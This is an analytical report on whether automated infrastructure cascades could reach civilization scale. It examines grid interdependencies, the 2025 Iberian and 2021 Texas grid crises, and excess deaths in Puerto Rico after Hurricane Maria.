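# Could a cascade of automated infrastructure failures reach civilization scale?

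## What would count as a civilization-scale infrastructure failure

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems a society cannot do without for long, which Schauer (2018) describes as assets or systems "essential for the maintenance of vital societal functions". In practice that means electricity, communications, fuel, water, payments and transport, together with services such as hospitals that need all of them. A failure in one system that causes failures in others is a cascade. The large cascades on record have ended, some within hours and some after months. Software, some of it artificial intelligence (AI), now runs a growing share of this infrastructure without waiting for a person. This raises the question of whether a future cascade could cross borders, take down several services together and fail to end. Answering it requires distinguishing a very bad outage from a civilization-scale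 failure.

### How the systems depend on one another

*Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) is the standard treatment of how infrastructures depend on one another. It cites the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 telecommunications satellite and California's long power crisis as evidence that problems in one infrastructure affect others.

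Most of these links involve the electricity grid. *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (2025) describes how grid operators use telecommunications to monitor and switch remote equipment, power stations need gas for fuel and water for cooling, and repair crews need roads. Each of those services also needs electricity.

Suppose a region loses power. Mobile phone masts run down their batteries within hours, so a fuel depot can no longer reach its tanker drivers. Filling stations cannot pump fuel or take card payments. The generator at a water pumping station works properly until it runs out of diesel, and then taps run dry even though the pipes are intact.

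According to the same review, telecommunications depended on the return of electricity for 93% of its recovery after extreme events, water supply for 89% and hospitals for 77%. A delay in restoring electricity therefore delays the recovery of these services too.

They also differ in how much slack they have. *SPARC* (Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how Europe's internet depends on its grid, describes how the planned switch-off of a double line in northern Germany on 4 November 2006 overloaded the lines beside it. The grid held for half an hour. Then line after line tripped, and within 15 seconds the continental grid had split into three islands. Engineers call this tight coupling, which means the parts have so little slack between them that a disturbance spreads before anyone can step in.

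### Cascades and common-mode failures

Many systems can also fail together without any of them causing the others to fail. This is called a common-mode failure, and it would happen if unconnected water pumps in five countries stopped in the same minute because they ran the same faulty control software. In a cascade, one failure causes another, as when a power cut stops a water pump. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a conceptual study of how AI failures could escalate, draws the same distinction and adds that simultaneous failures do not by themselves demonstrate a cascade.

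Europe's internet exchanges, the sites where networks hand traffic to one another, are vulnerable to both common-mode failures and cascades. Of the 552 buildings that Shreedhar and colleagues mapped, 255 host more than one exchange, so two exchanges that look independent to a network engineer may share a power supply and a backup generator. In the team's cascade simulation, knocking out the most central 5% of substations directly cut power to only 0.1% of exchange sites, but the share rose to between 9% and 52% once the damaged grid broke into islands. The range is wide because nobody can know in advance which islands would keep power.

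Cascades and common-mode failures call for different defences. Spare capacity and well-placed disconnection points stop a cascade but do little against a shared flaw. Varied equipment helps against a shared flaw, while a second copy of the flawed equipment does nothing. Common-mode failures also become widespread more easily, because the flaw is already present wherever the product is, whereas a cascade has to travel along wires, pipes and contracts.

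### The threshold and its three tests

Under this report's working definition, a failure reaches civilization scale when several basic services go down across many countries, repair stalls, and the outage lasts long enough to cause mass death or the breakdown of government. A failure that stops spreading and is repaired while the surrounding society still functions is a bounded failure, even if it causes great harm.

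The first test is how widely the failure spreads. A blackout confined to one country is not civilization-scale, because neighbours with working grids can send crews, fuel and money.

Duration also matters, but no fixed number of days can serve as the threshold. Three days without heating are more dangerous in a hard January than in May. Published estimates of famine and death concern outages of about a year, but how soon the loss of any one service becomes dangerous depends on how long its stocks last.

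The remaining test, and the most important, is whether the failure blocks its own repair, because even a broad and long failure will end if repairs can continue. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how a communications failure hinders the emergency response, and how the slower repairs then prolong the communications failure. They also note that a society can keep its equipment and experts but lose the ability to get them where they are needed. NESO, the operator of Great Britain's grid, warned energy companies in a consultation draft of its *Electricity System Restoration Assurance Framework 2026/27* that mobile phones and landlines may work only briefly after a national power outage. It asked them what made them confident that they could restart the system regardless.

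Published definitions only partly match these tests. Jared Diamond's definition of societal collapse, quoted in *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (2018), is a drastic decrease in population or in political, economic or social complexity, "over a considerable area, for an extended time". This covers breadth and duration, but a considerable area might be a single empire, and the definition describes a society's condition afterwards, regardless of cause. The working threshold is stricter about geography and adds the test of repair.

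Sienicki and Sienicki use the phrase "civilization-scale catastrophe" without setting a number of deaths or years, and leave assessors to specify the event they mean. Following the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, they reserve "existential" for outcomes that permanently destroy or drastically curtail humanity's long-term potential. An infrastructure failure could pass all three tests above and still fall well short of that.

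This leaves three grades of harm. The first is severe disruption, which covers everything up to the threshold. The second is collapse with later recovery. Sienicki and Sienicki define civilizational collapse as a large and persistent decline in the organizational, technological, economic and institutional capacities that sustain global civilization, and on their account it could last for centuries and still be recoverable. The third is irreversible collapse, in which people survive but the conditions for rebuilding are permanently gone. Recovery requires enough capacity for a viable future, but not the return of today's institutions or machines. Showing that a collapse is irreversible requires explaining why every realistic route to recovery would stay closed, because a failure to recover by a given date doesn't prove permanence.

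They put the relation between the grades into a short formula:

P(permanent loss by way of a catastrophe) = p × (1 − Q)

Here p is the probability of the catastrophe, and Q is the probability that humanity then avoids every permanent endpoint, including extinction, irreversible collapse and the permanent loss of human influence over the future. In an invented example, a 1% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance of then avoiding these endpoints give a 0.1% chance of permanent loss through catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki supply no real values, and they count permanent losses that arrive gradually, without a catastrophe, in a separate term. The formula only organizes the estimate, but it shows where evidence from real outages can help. That evidence can inform p but offers almost nothing on Q, because no modern outage has been severe enough to test it.

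### Restoration time against backup endurance

Whether an outage turns deadly depends largely on its restoration time, R, and the backup endurance, B, of the services that depend on it. R is how long it takes to bring the failed service back, and B is how long a dependent service can run on its own batteries, fuel or stocks. If B is longer than R, the dependent service keeps running. If not, it is down for R − B. In Spain's blackout of April 2025, R was 16 hours. The industry standard for data centres requires B to be 12 hours, so a data centre with only the required fuel and no delivery would have lost power for the last four.

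Great Britain has published figures for both sides of the comparison. On restoration, NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Standard* legally requires the operator to be able, by 31 December 2026, to restore 60% of demand in each region within 24 hours of a total shutdown, and all of it within five days. The process begins with a black start, in which a few contracted generators start without outside power and energize small, separate parts of the network, which engineers then enlarge and join. NESO assumes that the first block of customers gets power two and a half hours after NESO confirms the emergency, and that another block follows every ten minutes on average. These figures are targets and modelling assumptions, and a real restart could be slower.

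Few British phone masts can run for long without mains power. Ofcom's *Mobile RAN Power Resilience* (2025), a report by the British communications regulator, found that about 20% of mast sites have backup for at least one hour and 5% for at least six. Around two thirds of the population could still reach emergency services in a power cut of up to about an hour, because a phone can use any available network for an emergency call. Backup is limited because about 90% of British power cuts last between three minutes and three hours, and because Ofcom estimates that keeping emergency calls available to almost everyone for four hours would cost roughly £1 billion. Ofcom revised its guidance in June 2026, and the new passage quoted in ISPreview's *Ofcom Update Guidance on Power Backup and Resilience in UK Mobile Networks* (2026) sets no fixed number of hours of backup. Norway requires two hours,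 and four in rural areas.

Hospitals are far better off. NHS England's *Health Technical Memorandum* (2021) recommends enough diesel on site to run each standby generator at full load for 200 hours, a little over eight days. Some recent building projects have cut that to 72 hours, according to IHEEM, the professional institute for healthcare engineers. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, requires only a plan for managing 96 hours without outside help, not 96 hours of fuel.

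The table sets these figures, and the data-centre standard, against the two British restoration targets. It assumes that nobody delivers fuel.

| Service | Backup endurance | Hours down if power returns after 24 hours | Hours down if power returns after 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone mast, one-hour battery | 1 hour | 23 | 119 |
| Phone mast, six-hour battery | 6 hours | 18 | 114 |
| Data centre with the standard's minimum fuel | 12 hours | 12 | 108 |
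| Hospital with reduced fuel store | 72 hours | 0 | 48 |
| Hospital with full fuel store | 200 hours | 0 | 0 |

Even if restoration went exactly to plan, most of the mobile network would be down for most of a day in the places that wait longest under the 24-hour target. A hospital that started with a full store would still have 80 hours of supply left on day five.

A backup generator can run for more or less time than expected from its stored fuel. It will last longer if it runs below full load or if a tanker gets through. But the tank that feeds a hospital generator directly may hold only about ten hours of fuel, with the rest in bulk storage. If the pumps that transfer the fuel run on mains power, the generator can stop with most of its diesel unused. NHS England therefore suggests having at least one pump that works by battery, diesel or hand.

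The two times also affect each other, which links the comparison to the third test, because a failure blocks its own repair when the repairers' backup power runs out before the repair is done. Any figure for R assumes that the people and machines doing the restoring still have power. NESO assumes that its control and monitoring system will last at least 72 hours, and companies with 83% of the generating capacity under its agreements have confirmed that by the end of 2026 their plants will be able to withstand 72 hours without outside supply. Full restoration is planned to take up to 120 hours. The 72 hours are enough if most customers are back on the first day, as intended. If the early restarts kept failing until the third day, engineers would begin to lose their instruments and generators, and R would start to grow.

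### Two positions

One view holds that infrastructure failures stay bounded. It assumes that they remain local or regional, that enough repair capacity survives inside or outside the damaged area, and that people improvise when services stop. The record of real incidents supports this view well. *The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures* (Van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2011) studied media reports of incidents, and Luiijf and Klaver published a further analysis in 2021. A reference page hosted by the German research organization Fraunhofer summarizes both as finding that mutual dependencies hardly ever appear in real incidents and have only a weak effect when they do. Without such dependencies, a failure can't sustain itself, because it ends once it reaches systems that no others depend on.

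The table shows a limit to this finding. In a two-hour power cut, the batteries at the most important sites mostly last, so the grid's need for telephones doesn't affect what happens. An incident record made up largely of short failures would therefore show few loops, even if loops were common in long failures.

The opposing view starts from theory. *6G Resilience* (2025) explains that in linked power and communications networks, one failed component can set off several failures in the other network, and if these spread far enough, both networks can collapse completely. Such results come from models, and *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (2026) warns that models based only on how components are connected can mislead, since real failures also spread through the way people and machines operate the system. In *How Hazard-Related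 Disruptions Become System-Wide Crises*, Bahmani (2026) reviewed 43 cascading disasters between 1980 and 2025 and found that severity depended less on the length of the chain than on which critical functions failed, and that connected systems often lacked any fallback. The review excluded deliberate attacks, and because it included only cases that had already cascaded, it cannot show how often a disruption becomes a cascade.

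The second view adds three mechanisms involving AI that have no historical test. Many operators may come to use the same few models, which creates a shared weakness across countries whose infrastructure is not physically connected. Automated systems can act on one another faster than people can deliberate. And organizations may grow so dependent on AI that switching it off would itself do serious damage. Sienicki and Sienicki discuss each of these mechanisms but treat them as conditional. AI can also detect faults and speed up the response to them. Tested fallback systems and retained human skill reduce the damage from switching it off.

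An entry in NESO's risk register illustrates the disagreement. The operator is introducing software that recommends restoration routes to its control engineers during a black start. It rated a delay to the software as likely, at four out of five, but rated the harm from a delay at one, the lowest score, because the engineers could fall back on manual processes. While the harm score stays at one, past failures are a fair guide to the next. The second view concerns a grid where the harm score would be five, because engineers have relied on the software for years without practising manual restoration, and where operators in many other countries rely on the same product.

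## Iberia 2025 and Texas 2021: a grid that collapsed and one that nearly did

On 28 April 2025 the electricity grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and engineers had them running again within 16 hours. In February 2021 the Texas grid came within minutes of collapse. Its operators saved it by cutting off power to millions of people, some for up to four days in freezing weather. Spain could restart with electricity from France and Morocco, but Texas would have had to restart almost alone, using emergency generators that ran on natural gas, which was in short supply.

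### How the Iberian grid collapsed

The Iberian blackout cut off power to between 50 and 60 million people. It stopped trains and traffic signals and disrupted telecommunications and card payments. News reports at the time linked fewer than ten deaths to it. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, convened 49 experts to investigate. Their *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage.

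Regional coordinators had judged the grid secure that morning, according to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025). Under the usual test, a secure grid can lose any single line or power station and keep running. But *The prologue of the Iberian Peninsula blackout on 28th April 2025*, by Rouco Rodríguez, Echavarren Cerezo and Lobato Miguélez, reports unstable voltages during the preceding week and again that morning. Only ten conventional power stations were steadying the voltage, fewer than usual, and few of those were in the south, where most of the solar power was.

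Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the part of an alternating current that flows back and forth without delivering any net energy. Equipment that produces reactive power raises the local voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Bialek (2026) explains in *Iberian blackout* that a heavily loaded transmission line absorbs reactive power, while a lightly loaded one produces it. Voltages therefore tend to rise when lines carry little current.

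Half an hour before the collapse, power flows across the peninsula began to swing back and forth about 0.63 times a second. Bialek attributes this to faulty controls at a solar plant. A slower swing between Iberia and eastern Europe followed at 12:19. The Spanish and French operators had an agreed procedure for such swings. They reconnected lines to strengthen the network, reduced exports to France, and switched off some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power. The swings died away, but all three measures raised the voltage.

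The table covers the final 90 seconds, with times in Central European Summer Time. It combines ENTSO-E's figures with those in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed summary of the 472-page final report.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to climb. Over the next 48 seconds large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts (MW), and small wind and solar units begin to disconnect |
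| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in five provinces disconnect within about a second, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia falls out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding begins |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
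| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, still exporting Spanish power, stops |
| About 12:33:30 | The whole peninsula is without voltage |

The grid collapsed completely 33 seconds after the Granada disconnection. By 12:33:18 Spain had lost about 2,500 MW of generation, roughly a tenth of the demand it was supplying. No generator in Portugal had yet disconnected.

### Why automatic protection fed the cascade

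Generators have relays that disconnect them when the voltage gets dangerously high. This prevents damage to the generator, but in Spain it also removed something that was holding the voltage down. Most Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, which means that they absorbed reactive power in constant proportion to their output:

reactive power absorbed = output × tan(arccos(power factor))

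*The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) calculates this effect for a power factor of 0.98, where the ratio of reactive to active power is about 0.2. When the large plants cut their output by 500 MW, they absorbed about 100 megavars (MVAr, the unit of reactive power) less, although the voltage was already rising. Plants that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power altogether. The Granada transformer's plants had been absorbing 165 MVAr, and losing them raised the voltage at other plants, which their relays then disconnected too.

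Many relays acted too soon. The main grid near Granada was at 417.9 kilovolts (kV) when the transformer disconnected, inside the normal European range of 380 to 420 kV. The relays there measured voltage on the plant's side of the connection, a voltage the grid operator did not see. According to Digital Substation, at least ten disconnections broke the applicable rules. Even correct settings left little margin, because Spain allowed its grid to run at up to 435 kV and required some generators to stay connected only up to that voltage.

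Other defences were too slow or too weak. Several conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than the operator expected and faced no financial penalty for the shortfall. At 12:32 the operator was using only about 58% of its shunt reactor capacity, but staff had to choose and switch each reactor by hand. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. Only equipment that adjusts itself continuously could have helped.

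The collapse was therefore a cascade that depended on a common-mode weakness. Each disconnection caused the next, but the voltage could climb so far only because hundreds of separately owned plants followed the same fixed rule. None of this required AI. The relays followed simple instructions, each protecting its own machine without information about the wider grid. The panel's remedy includes more automation, with reactors that switch themselves and renewable plants that respond to voltage. Many of those plants already had the necessary equipment. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes that the Spanish operator had asked to change the rule and was waiting for the regulator's approval.

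### Why load shedding did not stop it

Load shedding, which means disconnecting some customers, is designed for falling frequency. The current on an alternating-current grid completes 50 cycles a second (50 hertz, or Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America, reversing direction within each cycle. When customers use more power than the generators produce, the generators slow down and the frequency drops. Relays automatically disconnect some customers at set frequencies to restore the balance, because a deep fall would make the remaining generators disconnect to protect themselves.

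Iberia's frequency fell once the grid had lost so much generation, and the load-shedding relays disconnected customers as intended. But those customers no longer absorbed reactive power, and the lines that had served them carried less current. Both effects raised the voltage, which disconnected more generators. In the last moments the frequency dropped to about 46.1 Hz while the voltage reached 470 kV, according to *Spain’s Historic Blackout Blamed On Poor Voltage Control* (2025). The Spanish government's inquiry also concluded that load shedding may have made the overvoltage worse.

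In the expert panel's simulations, even much more inertia would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of Europe. Inertia is the energy stored in heavy spinning generators, which slows any change in frequency. Solar panels provide none, and many commentators blamed the blackout on a lack of it, but Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, reported more inertia than ENTSO-E recommends.

Automatic protection worked well at the French border. Relays cut the connecting lines within seconds, and apart from a small area near the border, the rest of the continent had no significant disturbance. The whole Iberian grid collapsed, but the neighboring French grid kept working.

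### Restarting a dead grid

A power station needs electricity to start because its pumps, sensors, controls and generator all require power. After a blackout, operators restart the grid in stages, a process called a black start. They first open switches to divide the network, so that the first generator does not have to supply the whole country at once. They then start a station that has its own starting supply, such as a battery or diesel engine. Hydroelectric plants suit this job because they need little power to start and their water is already stored behind the dam.

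The station then sends power along a single line to a larger plant, which uses it to start. Engineers connect customers a block at a time, matching each block with more generation, since a large mismatch would shut the small system down again. A lightly loaded line also raises the voltage, so they have to watch for the overvoltage that brought down the Iberian grid. Before joining two of these small systems, or islands, they must synchronize them.

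Spain could skip the first stages of restoration in some places. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) describes how the operator first drew power from France and Morocco, then also black-started selected plants. Hydroelectric stations played a large part. Eight electrical islands were running by 15:30. Black-start attempts failed in Galicia, Cantabria, Andalusia and several other areas, which engineers re-energized from neighbouring areas.

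Portugal began restoring its grid alone, using two black-start plants, which can start without power from the grid, and received power from Spain at 18:36. Its transmission grid was complete again at 00:22, just under 12 hours after the collapse. Spain's was complete at about 04:00, around 15 and a half hours after the collapse. These times are for the transmission grids only. UKERC says the last supplies were restored after around 17 hours, and the Spanish government's inquiry counted the restoration phase as ending at 14:36 the next day, according to WattClarity's *The Non-Confidential Report (182 pages) into the Iberian blackout*.

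Three problems slowed the restart. Some black-start units did not start. Solar plants that nobody could control remotely started generating again as engineers energized the lines, which upset the balance of the small islands. Voice communications also failed at local distribution companies and power stations, although the national operators' own systems kept working. Britain's grid operator has warned of the same problem. In Spain, the communications failure delayed the restart but did not stop it, because its coordinators could still talk to one another. The panel recommended at least 24 hours of independent communications for operators and key generators, and a realistic test of every black-start unit every three years.

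Having links to neighbouring grids mattered more than how much power those links could carry. Damian Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, told Reuters that doubling the capacity would not have prevented the blackout or sped up the recovery, as The Sun (Malaysia) reported. The first large plants need only a modest amount of outside power to start.

### How close Texas came

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates the state's separate grid, which has only limited direct-current links to the rest of the United States. In mid-February 2021 a winter storm brought record cold, and on the evening of the 14th demand reached a winter record of 69,871 MW as people heated their homes. Then equipment froze at power stations across the state. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the inquiry by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the body that sets grid reliability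 standards (NERC), reconstructed the night of 14–15 February almost minute by minute.

At 1:20 a.m. ERCOT ordered local grid companies to cut off 1,000 MW of customer demand. The frequency recovered briefly, but power stations kept failing, and by 1:49 it was down to 59.504 Hz. Further orders at 1:45 and 1:50 brought the total ordered cuts to 5,000 MW. At 1:51 the frequency fell below 59.4 Hz. If it stayed below that level for nine minutes, relays would disconnect about 17,000 MW of generation, more than a quarter of everything then running.

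The frequency bottomed out at 59.304 Hz at 1:54. ERCOT ordered another 3,500 MW cut a minute later, and the frequency climbed back above the threshold after 4 minutes and 23 seconds, with 4 minutes and 37 seconds left on the timer. A final cut of 2,000 MW at 2:00 brought the total to 10,500 MW and returned the frequency to normal.

How fast frequency falls depends on the shortfall and on the energy stored in the spinning generators. At the first instant, before anything responds:

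fall in hertz per second = (normal frequency × shortfall) ÷ (2 × stored energy)

The stored energy in Texas ranged from 254 to 349 gigawatt-seconds during the emergency. Suppose that a 1,000 MW (1 gigawatt) power station fails at the low end of that range:

60 × 1 ÷ (2 × 254) ≈ 0.12 Hz per second

With no response, the frequency would take about six seconds to drop from 60 Hz to 59.3 Hz, where Texas's automatic load shedding begins. At the high end it would take about eight seconds, and at 94 gigawatt-seconds of inertia, the level ERCOT treats as critical, just over two.

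The frequency actually fell far more slowly, by about 0.3 Hz between 1:44 and 1:49, which by the same formula corresponds to an average shortfall of only about 10 MW. Power stations lost 1,712 MW in those five minutes, but load shedding, other generators and lower consumption offset nearly all of it. The slow fall gave operators time to act. If the timer had run out, a sudden loss of 17,000 MW would have pulled the frequency down by about 2 Hz per second, far too fast for control room operators to respond.

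Even then, a total blackout was not certain. Texas has relays that can automatically disconnect at least a quarter of its demand, and they would have acted as the frequency fell past 59.3 Hz. They might have stopped the decline, but they might also have disconnected too much demand or pushed up local voltages, which could have disconnected more generators. FERC and NERC concluded that only a detailed simulation could show how far the blackout would have spread.

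### Gas, electricity and the restart that Texas did not need

The grid avoided collapse, but ERCOT's load shedding peaked at 20,000 MW that evening and lasted nearly three days. Power companies had planned to rotate the cuts so that no one went without power for long. They struggled to do this at such a scale because they could not disconnect hospitals, other critical sites or the circuits reserved for automatic shedding. More than 4.5 million people lost power and heating, many cities lost safe tap water, and at least 210 people died. The emergency ended as temperatures rose and power stations returned to service.

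During those days, failures in the gas and electricity systems made each other worse. Wells and processing plants froze, so gas-fired power stations ran short of fuel. The resulting power shortage forced operators to cut off circuits, including some that supplied gas facilities. Most of the gas production and processing sites that FERC and NERC surveyed were not on the lists of critical customers that companies avoided cutting off. Gas output fell further, leaving power stations with even less fuel.

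Nobody knows how strong this loop was, because weather was also cutting power to gas sites and FERC and NERC could not separate its effect from that of load shedding. They found that load shedding caused only part of the decline in gas, and that freezing caused most of the power station failures in the crucial early hours. Hartley, Medlock and Hung (2026) give more weight to fuel. They call the failure to address risks along the supply chain a major contributor, but stress that no single problem explains the outage. The loop is still a clear example of mutual dependence, which was rare in the studies of incident records in the previous section, and it appeared in an outage that lasted for days. Texas has since passed a law requiring regulators to identify critical gas facilities and have them prepare for extreme weather.

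A full collapse would have made this loop much more dangerous, because the restart depended on gas. All 28 of the state's black-start units used it as their main fuel, and many of them failed during the storm. The counts vary with what each source includes:

- De Chant (2021), in *Texas’ “failsafe” generators failed, risking weeks-long catastrophe*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports trouble at 9 of the 13 primary units and 6 of the 15 secondary ones.
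- *Invest in Black Start Generation*, citing a working group's presentation, gives the same figure for the primary units but 12 of the 15 secondary ones.
- *Texas power grid too reliant on natural gas* reports that 82% of the units had an outage or reduced output at some point, which would be 23 of the 28.

These totals cover the whole storm, so they do not show how many units were unavailable at 2 a.m. on 15 February. Some failures were long, with one Houston unit down for nearly two and a half days, according to *Texans pay millions for units that can restart power grid*. The units that did work would have needed gas. In most cases, gas cannot be produced, processed or moved without electricity, according to a 2023 study by FERC and NERC staff quoted in EUCI's *Coordination of Texas electric and natural gas sectors*. The staff also found that the gas and electric industries exchanged too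 little information to plan a restart together.

Press accounts estimated that a statewide blackout would likely have lasted weeks or even months. Those figures are guesses, since Texas has never had to restart its whole grid. They are plausible if fuel suppliers needed power to operate and generating units needed that fuel to restart, but much less plausible if enough units had gas or another fuel on site.

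### Does a record of restored grids mean the next will be restored?

The largest blackout on record by number of people affected struck India on two successive days in July 2012. The table compares it with the Iberian blackout and two earlier blackouts in Europe and North America. The numbers of people are rounded, and India's is the population of the affected regions, many of whom had no electricity supply before the blackout.

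| Blackout | People affected | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 30 and 31 July 2012 | More than 600 million on the second day | About 13 hours, then about 8 | Power from neighbouring regions that had stayed live, and restarted power stations |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | 50–60 million | About 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain | Links to France and Morocco, and black starts |
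| Italy, September 2003 | About 56 million | Up to about 18 hours | Links to neighbouring countries, and restarted power stations |
| Northeastern United States and Ontario, August 2003 | About 50 million | Up to four days in parts of the United States | Power from neighbouring areas that had stayed live |

The number of people affected is a poor guide to how long a blackout lasts. India's blackout reached at least ten times as many people as Iberia's and ended sooner. Restoration is usually fast because a collapse leaves most equipment intact. The relays that drove the Iberian cascade also protected the generators from damage, leaving them ready to run once engineers could restart them.

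The fact that every great blackout has ended does not alone show that the next one will. UKERC cites an estimate of one or two major outages worldwide each year, or about 45 over three decades. If the true chance of a grid staying down were 6% per outage, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance that all 45 ended in restoration.

Spain's mainland grid had never suffered a total blackout before 2025. Rouco (2026), in *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025*, lists its most serious earlier incidents, in 1977, 1987 and 1994, none of which led to one. Anyone extrapolating from that record in early 2025 would have expected the grid to avoid a total blackout in the next emergency too. Instead, overvoltage caused a collapse through a mechanism that the defence plans did not cover. ENTSO-E has since traced a blackout in North Macedonia to overvoltage as well, according to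 Balkan Green Energy News.

Texas is a more serious problem for the inference because its near miss does not appear in a list of blackouts. Every grid in the table restarted next to a grid that still had power. Texas had only limited links to its neighbours, and its black-start units all depended on the same fuel, whose supply was failing in the same storm. The successful restarts in the table therefore do not show how a restart in Texas would have gone.

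Even so, a Texas blackout lasting weeks would probably have been a bounded failure, though with a far higher death toll. The rest of the United States had working power stations, factories and roads, and could have sent fuel, mobile generators and crews. The cold also eased within days, which would have let gas wells thaw even without grid power. The restart could have stalled indefinitely only if that outside help had also failed.

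## Puerto Rico 2017 and Cuba 2026: months without reliable power

On 20 September 2017 Hurricane Maria left all of Puerto Rico, a US territory of about 3.3 million people, without electricity. Many households still had no power at the end of the year. In 2026 Cuba's national grid collapsed repeatedly while the United States blocked most of the island's oil imports. Engineers reconnected the grid within days each time, but most Cubans still had power for only part of the day. Puerto Rico provides the best evidence of how many people die in a long blackout, while Cuba shows what happens when a grid can restart but has too little fuel to run.

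### The hurricane and the rebuilding

Hurricane Maria came ashore in Puerto Rico as a category 4 storm, one step below the highest category. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* (Cowan, Zavala and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 37.9 inches (96 centimetres) of rain and floods six to nine feet deep. Wind, water and landslides brought down power lines across the island. Crews had to rebuild much of the network before the power stations could supply anyone, whereas in Iberia relays had switched off equipment that still worked.

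A month after Hurricane Maria, about 30% of people in Puerto Rico had electricity. Harvard researchers later surveyed households and found that, in the 103 days from the storm to 31 December, the average home spent 84 days without electricity, 68 without water and 41 without mobile phone coverage. Some customers didn't get power back until well into 2018.

Puerto Rico's power company was already bankrupt and could not have rebuilt the grid that fast on its own. The US Army Corps of Engineers and mainland power companies sent crews and materials, and the federal government paid most of the cost. Power returned district by district as the crews finished.

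### Why the death counts range from 64 to 4,645

The Puerto Rican government's first official count was 64 deaths, which included only those that doctors or officials had linked to the hurricane. *Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico* explains that few doctors knew how to fill in a death certificate after a disaster, and that paper records made the deaths harder to trace. If a diabetic died in November because her insulin had spoiled, her certificate would probably mention only diabetes.

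The later studies instead estimated excess deaths, or deaths above the number expected for the period without the storm. The government eventually adopted George Washington University's estimate, which GW Today's *Poor, Elderly Puerto Ricans Faced Risk of Dying* (2018) summarizes.

| Source of the count | Deaths | Period | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official count | 64 | From the storm onwards | Deaths that doctors or officials linked to the storm |
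| Harvard household survey | 4,645 (95% interval 793 to 8,498) | 20 September to 31 December 2017 | Interviews at 3,299 homes |
| George Washington University | 2,975 (95% interval 2,658 to 3,290) | September 2017 to February 2018 | Registered deaths compared with a statistical model |
| Cowan and colleagues | 1,650 | 13 September 2017 to 31 March 2018 | Registered deaths compared with the same dates a year earlier |

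The Harvard team did not have the full death records, which the government had not yet released. They asked households who had died and turned the answers into a death rate. A survey rate becomes a count for the whole island like this:

excess deaths = (death rate after the storm − normal death rate) × population × length of the period

This method's weakness is that the sample included few deaths. If the 3,299 homes had three people each, the survey covered about 9,900 people, or one islander in 333. At Puerto Rico's normal death rate of about 9 per 1,000 people a year, about 25 of them would have died in those 103 days anyway. The estimate of 4,645 is based on about 14 deaths beyond those 25 (4,645 ÷ 333).

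Chance makes such small numbers vary. For a total of 39 deaths, the typical variation is about the square root of 39, or 6, and a 95% interval extends about twice that far, or 12 deaths, in each direction. The true excess in a sample of this size could therefore be between 2 and 26 deaths. Multiplying by 333 gives roughly 700 to 8,700 deaths for the island, close to the published interval. The survey also missed people who lived alone and died, since nobody was left to interview.

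The George Washington team had the registered deaths, so sampling was not a problem. The difficulty was estimating how many people would have died without the storm, which the team did with a model that allowed for season, age, sex, local poverty and migration. Between the storm and the end of February, 241,251 people, about 8% of the population, left the island. A smaller population should have fewer deaths, so a simple comparison with earlier years would understate the excess.

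This explains part of the gap between 2,975 and the estimate of 1,650 by Cowan and colleagues, who subtracted one year's deaths from the next year's. Their death rates can be used to correct for the fall in population. The rate rose from 500.9 to 567.8 deaths per 100,000 people. (The paper gives the difference as 256, but it is about 67.) At the earlier rate, about 16,330 people in the smaller population would have died. The registry recorded 18,510 deaths, so the excess was about 2,180.

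Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the baseline. Cowan and colleagues used a single earlier year, which they acknowledge may not have been typical. They also cite a review of the competing estimates, which concluded that there were probably 3,000 to 3,500 excess deaths after accounting for migration. A figure of about 3,000 is therefore the most credible, and the Harvard survey is consistent with it.

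### How many of them died for lack of power?

The timing of the deaths suggests that wind and floods killed relatively few of the 3,000. When Hurricane Katrina struck Louisiana in 2005, about 40% of the excess deaths occurred on the day the levees broke. In Puerto Rico, the death rate rose by 74% on the day after landfall and then stayed above normal until mid-April. The George Washington team estimated 1,271 excess deaths in September and October, 347 in November, 479 in December, 558 in January and 320 in February.

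In the records that Cowan and colleagues compared, deaths from natural causes rose by 1,721, while accidental deaths rose by only 62. Heart and circulatory disease accounted for 367 of the additional deaths, Alzheimer's disease for 232 and diabetes for 200. Deaths from sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, rose from 409 to 566. Deaths from kidney failure, which patients survive only with regular dialysis, rose from 490 to 556. Cancer deaths fell by 126, possibly because patients left to get treatment elsewhere.

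Many of these illnesses become more dangerous without refrigeration, medical equipment or an open clinic. But Puerto Ricans lost clean water, passable roads and dry homes at the same time as electricity. Death rates in middle- and high-income towns returned to normal by December, while the risk of dying in the poorest towns was up to 60% above normal over the whole period. The poorest may have waited longest for power, but they may also have been sicker beforehand and less able to afford a generator.

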